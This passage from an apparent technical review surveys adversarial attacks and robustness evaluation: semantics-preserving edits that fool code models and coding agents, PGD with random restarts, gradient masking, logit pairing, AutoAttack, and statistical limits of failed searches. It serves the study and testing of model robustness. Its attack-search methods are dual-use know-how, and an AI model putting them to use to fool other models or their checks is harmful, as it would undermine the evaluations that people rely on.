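| 20 | 28.5 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 27.9 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 27.6 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 27.4 | 0.2 |

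F1 is still falling at 50 sequences, though more slowly. The attack lowers it by 10.4 points, compared with 8.1 at ten sequences. By the worst-of-$k$ formula, about 2% of all sequences, or some 640, would on average do more damage on a given program than the worst of 50 random ones. Many of these would duplicate one another. If order never mattered, the 32,768 sequences would reduce to 792 combinations, so the samples cover a larger share of the space than 50 in 32,768.

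Sampling more sequences also leaves the rest of the attack unchanged. The attack still chooses each sketch's words with one gradient step and places the edits at random. Because no model was trained at depth five, the results can't show how much protection was lost by taking the shortcut.

The training and test attacks also shared the same eight transformations, so a model could have learned to discount those patterns without becoming better at recognising equivalent programs in general. He, Xu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*. They trained four small code models to give a program and a rewritten version similar internal representations. Each rewrite used one of six kinds of edit. On test programs that combined the edits, performance improved in every comparison, by a median of 8.1 percentage points at finding equivalent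 programs and 3.6 at classifying programs by the problem they solve. This recovered only part of the performance lost to the edits. The improvement carried over to C and C++, although the extra training used only Java and Python. They still claim invariance only to the family of edits they used.

### Searching for the place as well as the word

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attack leaves the location of each edit to chance. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, optimised the location too. They write the altered program as

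$$P' = (1 - z) \cdot P + z \cdot u, \qquad \sum_i z_i \le k,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the attack changes place $i$ and 0 if not, and $u_i$ is the word that goes there. Here $k$ limits the number of places, whereas the $k$-adversary counts transformations in a sequence.

Gradient methods can't directly optimize yes-or-no choices, so Srikant and colleagues let $z$ and $u$ take values between 0 and 1 and run PGD. They then treat the results as probabilities and sample yes-or-no choices from them. Their best version alternates between optimizing the places while holding the words fixed, and vice versa. It also averages the loss over ten slightly different copies of $u$, because the loss surface is so jagged that the gradient at a single point can be unreliable.

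The attack was tested on Python functions whose names a seq2seq model had predicted perfectly. The figures show the share of words in those names that the model got wrong under attack.

| Attack | 1 place | 5 places |
|---|---|---|
| Random place, random word | 0% | 0% |
| Random place, optimised word (Ramakrishnan and colleagues) | 19.9% | 37.5% |
| Optimised place and word | 23.2% | 43.5% |
| Optimised place and word, with averaging | 30.3% | 51.7% |

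The older attack had therefore missed many failures. When the best attack could change 20 places, its success rate rose only to about 60%, so most of the damage came from the first few changes.

The better search also made a better training adversary. When the attack could change one place, training on the older attack cut the best attack's success rate from 30.3% to 19.1%, and training on the best attack cut it to 13.8%. The model trained on the best attack was also more robust to the older one (12.7% against 18.0%), so it had not adapted only to its own attack. Srikant and colleagues don't report five-place attacks on the trained models, so the question about depth remains open.

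Search also works against models of compiled code. *Fool Me If You Can* (Uhm, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attacked six models used to detect whether two pieces of compiled code do the same thing. A greedy attack that made different functions look alike succeeded up to 100% of the time, while adding fewer than 15 instructions on average. Which edits worked depended on each model's input. Reordering blocks of code fooled a model that doesn't use the program's control flow, but had less effect on two models that do.

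### How recent models cope

The strongest language models can follow several successive edits to a program when they reason step by step. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) gave models pairs of Python programs separated by one to five edits and asked whether the two programs behaved identically. Half the pairs were equivalent, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | 1 edit | 3 edits | 5 edits |
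|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, not asked to reason first | 97.4% | 87.6% | 75.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.2% | 98.7% | 97.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.9% | 93.6% | 91.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 67.4% | 60.7% |

Applying more edits hardly affected Qwen3's accuracy when the prompt asked for reasoning, but lowered it by 22 points when the prompt did not. With only one edit, the two prompts would have looked almost equally good. However, the edits were not chosen to fool any model, and judging whether two programs are equivalent is a different skill from giving the same answer to both.

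Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested something closer to that second skill. They asked models to predict the output of short Python programs before and after edits that preserved behaviour. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, fell from 99.2% to 76.4% after structural changes and to 75.8% after renaming. Gemini 3 Pro's fell less, from 99.2% to 95.8% after structural changes and to 98.4% after renaming.

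When Spiess and colleagues expanded the prompt to mention data types and errors, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original programs also fell, from 99.1% to 76.2%. Its high original score may therefore have depended on the benchmark's familiar form, including the prompt. If so, the GPT-5.2 result is weaker evidence about the effect of the code edits themselves. Spiess and colleagues also ran the models with default settings, which may not produce their best performance.

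The kind of edit can matter as much as the number of edits. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) applied four transformations to 23,144 functions, one matching place at a time, producing 48,182 variants. Negating a condition and swapping its branches lowered the detectors' performance by 15.8% on average, while splitting a compound condition into separate ones lowered it by 1.3%. One small model, UniXcoder, lost only 0.1% across the transformations, perhaps because its original training had taught it to represent altered versions of the same code similarly. Trying every place would also have made it possible to calculate the exact worst case for each function under one edit, but the published figures are averages.

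Models can become more robust without being attacked during training. In *SEMREP*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) first rewarded a model for writing new programs equivalent to a given one, then trained it to edit code. When they altered the formatting, syntax or documentation of test problems, 88.9% of the model's pass-or-fail results stayed the same, compared with 75.0% for a model that spent an equal training budget entirely on editing.

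In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the average effect of random rewrites on coding agents, which work through whole repositories over many steps. Each variant combined three of 14 transformations, applied at 70% of the matching places in the selected files. They tested all 16 combinations of four models, two agent programs and two benchmarks. The share of issues resolved fell in 13 combinations, and the fall was statistically significant in six. The largest fall, 6.7 percentage points, was for Claude Opus 4.5, and three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. Some agents noticed the odd code, and one found the rewrite in the repository's history and undid it.

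Mahmud and colleagues present these falls as lower bounds, since an adversary that used the agent's results to choose its rewrites could do more damage. That damage would be hard to measure because an agent's results vary between runs. If an agent solves a task on 90% of runs however the code is written, one run on each of 20 variants will produce at least one failure 88% of the time. A search that kept the worst variant would then count a chance failure as a successful attack, and could overstate the harm. To avoid this, a tester would have to rerun the agent several times on whichever variants the search selected.

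## Attack steps and random restarts

Pixels can change by very small amounts, so an attack on an image can follow the gradient directly instead of choosing from a list of edits. The usual method is PGD, which Mądry and colleagues start from a random point in the perturbation set and continue with the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big), \qquad x^0 = x + u.$$

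Here $x^t$ is the altered input after $t$ steps, $u$ is random noise within the box of allowed changes, and $\alpha$ is the step size. As in the fast gradient sign method, each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_{S(x)}$ then moves any pixel outside the box to the nearest allowed value. Each step takes two passes, so $R$ runs of $T$ steps take $2RT$ passes.

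The step size and number of steps limit how far an attack can travel. Mądry and colleagues let each pixel of a handwritten digit change by up to $\epsilon = 0.3$ in either direction, a range 0.6 wide. A 40-step attack with a step size of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, too little to cross that range. In other tests they took 100 steps of $2.5\epsilon/100$, enough to reach either end of the range from any starting point.

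### Unfinished climbs and wrong peaks

An attack can fail because it stops too early or because it climbs the wrong peak of the loss. Suppose that an input is a single number, which the adversary may change by up to 10 in either direction. There are two labels, so the model misclassifies the input once the loss exceeds 0.69. The loss is highest at a change of −10, where it is 1.12. It falls steadily to 0.12 at −5, rises to a lower peak of 0.60 at 3, and falls again as the change approaches 10. The table shows two runs of PGD with a step size of 1.

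| Step | Run A: change | Run A: loss | Run B: change | Run B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −5.5 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.51 | −6.5 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.57 | −7.5 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.57 | −8.5 | 0.82 (error) |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.57 | −9.5 | 1.02 (error) |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.57 | −10 | 1.12 (error) |

A two-step attack finds no error from either start. With more steps, run B finds an error on the third, and the projection stops it at the edge on the fifth. More steps can't help run A, which has overshot the lower peak and now moves back and forth across it, so it needs a new starting point. The loss at the start doesn't show which point to choose, since run A begins with the higher loss.

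A random restart runs the attack again from a new random point, and the attacker keeps the best result over all runs. If one run finds an error with probability $p$, the worst-of-$k$ formula gives the probability that at least one of $R$ independent runs does:

$$1 - (1-p)^R.$$

Here $p$ is the share of starting points that lead to an error, not the share of inputs the model gets wrong. For $p = 0.05$, 20 runs find at least one error 64% of the time, and 60 runs do so 95% of the time. In the example, the model errs on about 11% of the allowed range, but 25% of starting points lead to the higher peak if the run is long enough.

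Even so, random draws would be the better attack here. One five-step run takes ten passes and succeeds 25% of the time, while ten random draws include an error 68% of the time. Gradient attacks on rotations and shifts, which have only three parameters, also did worse than random draws. But with thousands of pixels, errors usually occupy far too small a share of the box for random draws to find them.

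### The argument for a universal first-order adversary

Restarts matter less if every peak in the loss is about equally high. To test whether this is so, Mądry and colleagues took five images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and five from CIFAR-10. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image until the loss levelled off. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The peaks were about as far apart as two random points in the box of allowed perturbations would be.

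They also varied the number of steps and runs against their adversarially trained digit classifier, which had 98.8% accuracy on unaltered images.

| Steps per run | Runs | Total steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Longer runs lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points for 2.5 times the computation, and 20 runs lowered it by 2.8 points for 20 times the computation. Restarts can lower accuracy even when losses are tightly clustered, because small differences matter when an image is near the threshold for an error. If an image's peak losses ranged from 0.65 to 0.75 in the two-label example, only some runs would fool the model.

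Increasing the attack from 7 steps to 20 lowered accuracy on photographs from 50.0% to 45.8%, and Mądry and colleagues found that other settings didn't lower it much further. During training, they ran the attack only once each time an image came up, since the image would get a new random start the next time. If 5% of starting points led to an error, 100 passes over the data would use one of those points about five times per image, though the model would be changing between passes.

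"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that PGD reaches loss peaks of similar height from different random starts. It infers that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that a network robust to PGD will resist every attack that relies only on gradients. This inference also depends on the paper's conjecture that no other gradient method would find much higher peaks. The paper acknowledges that isolated peaks with much higher loss might exist, but argues that first-order methods would struggle to find them. It compares this to cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computing power rather than all possible attackers.

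Mądry and colleagues' own digit classifier shows how much the argument depends on the perturbation set. When they limited the total (Euclidean) size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, PGD found no errors even at a distance of 4.5, which is large enough to change the digit a person would see. An attack that used only the model's predictions, not its gradients, showed that the network was much more fragile. They suspect that the network's first layer had learned to threshold pixels, which hid the gradient.

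This is an example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are uninformative, so gradient attacks fail even though damaging inputs exist. The loss surface may be covered with small peaks that trap the attack, or so flat that the gradient gives no direction. Extra steps and restarts can often overcome the first problem but help little with the second.

### Logit pairing

A defence called logit pairing showed how badly a short attack can mislead. A classifier's logits are the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty to adversarial training for any difference between the logits of an original image and those of its adversarial version:

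$$\text{training loss} + \lambda \,\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert^2,$$

where $f$ gives the logits and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They also proposed two cheaper methods that need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen original images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

On ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing had a reported accuracy of 27.9% under attack, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone. The attacks were targeted, meaning they tried to produce a particular wrong label. They could change each colour value by up to 16/255 and took at most ten steps.

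Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the released test code reduced accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. When any wrong label counted as success, accuracy fell to 0.1%. The loss around test images was bumpier than for an ordinary network, and attacks took longer to increase it but still succeeded.

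The comparison with the reported 27.9% is not exact. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released model but said their published figures came from other, unreleased models.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a wider range of models in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). They first tried many combinations of step size and number of steps, then added restarts. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 handwritten digits. The larger steps were about 20 times the default size.

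| Training | 1 run of 40 default steps | 1 run of 200 larger steps | 10,000 runs of 200 larger steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing on an ordinary model | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The two defences that needed little compute lost nearly all their apparent robustness. Adversarial training lost only 7 points, although the strongest attack took two million steps per image. Adversarial logit pairing also remained robust on digits, but its advantage over adversarial training was small. Adding adversarial logit pairing to a model trained entirely on adversarial examples lowered accuracy under the strongest attack from 88.0% to 85.7%.

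The logit-squeezing results also show why the restart formula has to be applied to each image separately. One tuned run left 39% of the digits correctly classified. If the attack had the same chance of success on every digit, five independent runs would have left about 1%. Yet 5% of the digits survived 10,000 runs, so the chance of success must vary greatly between images. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses for individual digits under clean logit pairing and found that some were misclassified from only a few starting points. The tight clustering that Mądry and colleagues saw is therefore not a general property of neural networks.

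A weak attack can also reverse the ranking of two defences. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a logit-pairing model released by Kannan and colleagues had 31.8% accuracy under one run of ten steps, compared with 25.5% for an adversarially trained model. Under 100 runs of 400 steps, the logit-pairing model's accuracy fell to 3.6% and the adversarially trained model's to 16.3%. Most of the logit-pairing model's fall came from making the run longer and tuning it, which lowered its accuracy to 10.0% before restarts were added. On the digit models, restarts caused about half of the fall.

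### When the gradient vanishes

Some masking comes from the loss function instead of from bumps in the surface. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how this happens with cross-entropy. If $z_i$ is the logit for label $i$ and $p_i$ its probability, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y).$$

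When the model is almost certain of the correct label, the probabilities of the wrong labels are so close to zero that a computer may round them all to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no gradient to follow. Suppose the correct label is cat and the logits for cat, dog and fox are 3, 1 and 0, so the probability of cat is 0.84. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the predicted label for any input, but the probability of cat then rounds to 1 and the gradient becomes zero.

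Croce and Hein replace cross-entropy with a ratio of differences between logits:

$$\frac{z_{\text{rival}} - z_y}{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{third}}},$$

where $z_{\text{rival}}$ is the highest logit of any wrong label, and $z_{\text{first}}$ and $z_{\text{third}}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. In the cat example this is −2/3 both before and after the multiplication. The loss becomes positive only when the model errs, which also avoids the problem of a high cross-entropy without a wrong answer.

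The choice of loss can greatly affect how robust a classifier appears. One CIFAR-10 classifier had 81.3% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 79.7% under an attack using cross-entropy, but only 41.2% under an attack using a targeted version of the new loss.

### Getting more from the same number of steps

Large steps explore the box but overshoot the peaks that small steps climb accurately. Small steps, however, may never leave the area around the starting point. In the one-dimensional example, steps of 20 would take run A from 0.5 to the right edge and then to the left edge, where it would find the error that steps of 1 always miss. If run A had stayed near the lower peak, halving the step size from 1 to 0.5 would have let it reach the top.

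Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$, the full width of the box, and shrinks it according to its progress. With a budget of 100 steps, the algorithm checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since then and the step size wasn't halved at the previous check. After each halving, the search returns to the best point found so far. Each update also uses momentum, carrying over a quarter of the previous move.

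Auto-PGD was compared with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy, the best PGD version reduced average accuracy to 54.8% and Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.0%. With the ratio loss, the figures were 50.5% and 48.5%. The adaptive step size therefore lowered accuracy by about one or two points, while switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to the ratio loss lowered it by more than five.

An attack can also vary its search by aiming at different wrong labels. Restarts with an ordinary loss may all move towards the same wrong label, even if another would be easier to reach. Croce and Hein compared five random restarts of Auto-PGD with nine runs that each aimed at a different label. The targeted runs reduced accuracy further on 35 of 36 models for photographs, in one case to 35.9% instead of 48.4%, though nine runs take 80% more steps than five. On handwritten digits, the untargeted restarts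 usually did better despite taking fewer steps.

A third approach is to choose more varied starting points. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, note that random points in the box can be different images but produce nearly the same logits. Their method picks a random direction in logit space and takes two gradient steps that move the model's output in that direction. PGD then starts from the resulting image. On a robust CIFAR-10 model, the average distance between the logits of two starting points was 6.41 with this method and 0.38 with ordinary random starts.

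The table shows the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained. The totals for the diversified runs include the two extra steps.

| Attack | Steps × runs | Total steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, random starts | 20 × 20 | 400 | 46.06% |
| PGD, diversified starts | 20 × 20 | 400 | 44.45% |
| PGD, tuned | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.51% |
| Attack aimed at different labels | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.03% |
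| PGD, diversified starts, tuned | 150 × 20 | 3,000 | 44.00% |

Diversified starts lowered accuracy slightly more in 400 steps than tuned PGD did in 180,000. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 43.5% to 42.3%, and smaller still on digits, where it fell from 90.31% to 90.21%. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the digit network is closer to linear, so varied inputs already give varied outputs.

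*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that combines each new gradient with the previous search direction. The weight on the previous direction depends on how much the gradient has just changed, whereas Auto-PGD always carries over the same share of its last move. The attack searches further through the box and switches more often between rival labels.

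With five runs of 100 steps, this method succeeded more often than Auto-PGD on 63 of 64 robust models. A single run matched or beat five runs of Auto-PGD on about three quarters of the models, and each step took almost the same time in both methods. But the differences were small. On 17 models for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs with 100 labels, the five-run success rate was at most about one percentage point higher than Auto-PGD's.

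### Combining different attacks

An attack that works on most models can fail completely on a particular one, so Croce and Hein combined four attacks into an ensemble called AutoAttack. Its settings stay the same for every model:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted ratio loss, in nine runs aimed at different labels.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error, also with nine target labels.
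- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks in AutoAttack. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 models from published defences, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from 180 restarts of 200 steps.

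Some individual attacks failed badly. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% under the targeted version. FAB had no effect on another model, leaving its accuracy at 79.3%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. In both cases, restarting the failed attack would have been a poor use of compute.

AutoAttack's results also bear on the claim that PGD is universal. On the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, both versions of Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 90.6%, while Square Attack reduced it to 88.6%. The gap is only 2 points, but Square Attack uses no gradients, so it falls outside the class of attacks that the claim covers. On their CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 44.04%, almost the same as the best results in the table of diversified starts.

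### Searching over the design of the attack

If different models call for different attacks, a tester can search over the attacks themselves. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) divided known attacks into interchangeable parts: four loss functions, three ways of choosing which features to change, three measures of distance, four rules for updating the input, and two optional components, one of them a random starting point. These combine into $4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 4 \times 2 \times 2 = 576$ attacks, of which 568 were new.

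Sheatsley and colleagues ran all 576 attacks on seven datasets, including network traffic and malware as well as images. No single attack was best at every size of change. A random start was preferable in 51 of 83 statistically significant comparisons. They call this component "random restart", but the comparisons concern a single random start, not repeated runs. The random start did particularly badly when the adversary could change only a limited number of features, because the random noise used up most of that allowance before the search began.

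An attack's success on an ordinary model sometimes poorly predicted its success on a robust one. In one setting with handwritten digits, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained model. A tester who tunes an attack on an ordinary model could therefore choose one that is weaker than most against a robust model.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that automatically chooses attacks for each model. The tool first looks for layers that obstruct the gradient, and tries removing them or approximating their gradients. It generates candidate images on this modified model and checks them on the original. Next it builds a sequence of attacks, choosing each for its success on the images where the earlier ones failed. To save time, it tries many settings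 on a few images, keeps the best quarter, and repeats the test on twice as many images.

On 10 of 24 defences, Yao and colleagues' tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or slightly better. But it can only combine techniques already in its library, so human experts still have to invent new ones.

Researchers outside the field have also begun to use attacks to test general search methods. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) ran a simple gradient-free search with 1,000 random seeds per image, though some of their captions give 100. The search brightens randomly chosen pixels, keeping each change that doesn't lower its objective, until the classifier misclassifies the image. It then dims each changed pixel as far as it can while the image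 stays misclassified.

Different seeds produced different changes, often of different quality, and from this Zarzecki and Arabas conclude that the problem has many separate peaks. That is probably true, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. Every run begins at the original image and stops at the first error, so the runs could halt at different places on the slope of a single peak. The result also doesn't contradict the clustered losses that Mądry and colleagues found, because their runs continued until the loss levelled off.

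### Evaluations in 2026

AutoAttack remains the usual standard for testing the robustness of image classifiers. It determines the rankings on RobustBench, a public comparison of robust models, and researchers also use it in work on other subjects. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran all four of its attacks on 1,024 images per model.

Some papers shorten the evaluation to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, reduced the number of steps from 100 to 40, and tested only a quarter of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images. Its justification was that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early, while more steps rarely succeed on robust ones. Testing 2,500 images instead of 10,000 adds a random error of about one percentage point in either direction when accuracy is near 50%. Cutting the number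 of steps, however, can only make a model look more robust.

Smaller studies still use plain PGD. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, measured the accuracy of small classifiers of clothing images under attacks with 20 steps and three random restarts, keeping the worst result for each image. Durgule judged 20 steps sufficient because the loss had levelled off by then. This is good evidence that the climbs had finished, but they may not have reached the highest peak. In the one-dimensional example, run A's loss levels off even though it is on the wrong peak. Durgule also found that the average loss followed a similar path during attacks on adversarially trained models with substantially different robust accuracies, so the shape of the curve was a poor measure of robustness.

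Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack doesn't indicate how close it has come to the worst case, and that testers can't adjust how much computation it uses, which reaches 7,566 forward and backward passes per image. They instead start with a large pool of attacks that search for the smallest damaging change. They record the smallest change any attack finds for each image, and use these results as the standard for judging combinations of attacks that need less computation.

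A combination starts with no attacks, and each step gives more passes to whichever attack brings the largest improvement per added pass. Some attacks receive only 100 or 200 passes, because running them for longer rarely finds a smaller change.

Scionis and colleagues tested the combinations on 13 defences that they had not used to build them. With changes measured by Euclidean distance, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 using 4,000 passes. With changes measured by the sum of all pixel differences, they did so on eight using 4,000 passes and on all 13 using 12,000. When the limit applied to each pixel separately, as in most of the experiments above, they matched or beat it on at most 10. The standard is only the best result from the researchers' own pool, so the distance to the true worst case is unknown.

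## What an unsuccessful search shows

Testers often stop an attack once extra steps and restarts no longer find a worse input, and treat the result as the worst case. They are assuming, without stating it, that the extra search would probably have found a worse input if the perturbation set contained one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari stress that a failed finite search does not by itself prove that a model is robust.

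A search can miss an existing error when all the runs share a flaw, such as relying on masked gradients, or when the attack can't produce some members of the set, as with a paraphrase generator that never uses certain phrasings. Even a sound attack may miss an error if it rarely succeeds.

### How rare a success can be

Suppose that $R$ independent runs on one input all fail. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^R$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value that brings the chance down to 5%:

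$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/R} \approx \frac{3}{R}.$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Twenty failed runs are consistent with a success probability of up to 14% per run, and a thousand with up to 0.3%. If $p$ is at this upper limit, another $R$ runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. So after $R$ failures, a tester can't rule out that an adversary with the same attack and budget would very probably succeed.

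Pooling many inputs doesn't solve this. If 20 runs fail on each of 1,000 images, the 20,000 failures limit the average success probability to 0.015%. But a worst-case claim has to hold for every image, and that average is compatible with a success probability of 14% on one image and zero on the other 999.

### False plateaus

When success probabilities vary between inputs, the results can level off long before the attack has found most of the errors. Suppose a model is vulnerable on every test input. Half the inputs are easy to attack, with $p = 0.5$, and half are hard, with $p = 0.001$.

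| Runs per input | Easy inputs broken | Hard inputs broken | All inputs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1% | 50% |
| 20 | 100% | 2% | 51% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Doubling the runs from 10 to 20 breaks only another 0.5% of the inputs. A tester who stopped at 20 runs would report a robust accuracy of 49%, although the true figure is zero.

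Counting how many runs break each input gives some warning that the search is incomplete. With 1,000 inputs and 100 runs, each easy input breaks about 50 times, while about 45 of the hard ones break exactly once. Dividing 45 by 100 gives an estimate of 0.45 newly broken inputs on the next run, which matches the true rate, so the search is still finding errors, though slowly. But this method would miss inputs that each run has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking, because hardly any of them would have broken even once.

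Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately created false plateaus in *SoundnessBench*. To test verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that a perturbation set contains no errors, they needed real errors that attacks would miss. For each of 26 small networks, they generated ten random inputs and chose one altered version of each. They then trained the network to misclassify those versions by a small margin while resisting PGD in the rest of each perturbation set.

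They kept an example only if 1,000 PGD runs of 5,000 steps each, followed by AutoAttack, found no error. Of the 260 examples, 206 passed. A tester would have wrongly counted all 206 as robust after five million PGD steps on each.

The location of the errors helps explain why attacks miss them. Each planted error is near a corner of the box of allowed changes, where every number changes by at least 98% of the allowance. A box with 25 adjustable numbers has about 34 million corners. The errors also tend to be very close to inputs the network gets right. In two networks Zhou and colleagues examined, the average distances were about 0.0003 and 0.0007, compared with allowed changes of 0.5 and 0.2.

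These networks show that a long plateau can be false, but not how often it is, because ordinary training doesn't deliberately hide errors. The networks may be safe enough against an adversary using the same attacks, who would also miss the errors, but not against whoever trained them, who knows where the errors are.

### Covering most of the space

A tester might instead measure how much of the perturbation set the search has covered. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) examines what this measurement can guarantee for models that score the individual steps of a written solution. Shihab and Afrin divide the possible edits to a solution into cells, search for the most damaging edit in each cell, and then repair the model.

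Shihab and Afrin prove that finding and repairing the failures in a high percentage of cells, such as 96%, does not by itself imply that the worst remaining failure is small. Suppose every cell is equally bad and the repair works perfectly on all but one. With enough cells, coverage can be as close to 100% as one likes, but the worst failure is still as bad as before.

They also demonstrate the problem on an artificial 24-by-24 grid where they know the severity of every cell. The severe failures lie within a few smooth peaks. The search moves between neighbouring cells, and a simulated repair reduces the severity of every visited cell to 0.0167, where 1 is the original maximum.

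| Evaluations | Share of cells covered | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.000 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.954 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.954 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.616 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.149 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 |

Increasing coverage from 55% to 82% did not reduce the worst case. At 96%, about 23 of the 576 cells remained unvisited, and the worst of them had 62% of the original maximum severity. If the worst case had fallen in proportion to the uncovered share, it would have been about 0.06. At 99.8%, a single unvisited cell had a severity of 0.149.

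Coverage does limit the average severity. At 96% coverage, the average is at most $0.96 \times 0.0167 + 0.04 \times 0.616 = 0.041$, and at most 4% of cells can exceed the repaired level.

The grid is a favourable case because each cell has only one severity, which a single visit reveals. A cell of real edits contains many different texts, so the highest severity found there is only a lower bound on the cell's maximum.

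### The condition that gives a bound

To bound the worst case, a tester needs to know how far any untested input can be from a tested one, and how much the loss can change over that distance. The covering radius $r$ is the largest distance from any member of the perturbation set to the nearest tested member. The loss has Lipschitz constant $L$ if it never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. Shihab and Afrin prove that

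$$\text{worst-case loss} \;\le\; \text{highest loss tested} + L \times r.$$

The proof is that every untested input lies within distance $r$ of a tested one, so its loss can exceed the tested input's loss by at most $L \times r$.

Suppose a tester rotates an image by every even number of degrees from −30 to 30, so that $r$ is 1 degree, and the highest loss is 0.50. If the loss can change by at most 0.1 per degree, it can't exceed 0.60 anywhere in the range. That is below the 0.69 at which a two-label model errs, so the model is robust to these rotations. If the loss can change by up to 0.3 per degree, the bound is 0.80, and the model could still err at an untested angle. The tester could then try every half degree, which takes 121 tests instead of 31. If the highest loss were still 0.50, the bound would fall to 0.575.

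$L$ must be a proven limit. The steepest change seen between tested inputs isn't enough, because a narrow peak that the tests missed may be steeper. Estimating $L$ from the same search therefore assumes much of what the tester wants to prove.

Shihab and Afrin illustrate this formula on a real reward model but do not claim a guarantee. Their $L$ of 0.46 is only the largest ratio they observed, and their distances are between 25 categories of edit, not between texts. Testing 5, 10, 15 or 20 of the categories leaves $r$ at 1, because at least one whole family of edits remains untested. The formula gives 0.48 in all four cases, which is higher than the largest failure their search had found before any repair (0.294). The formula's value falls to 0.02 only when they include all 25 categories.

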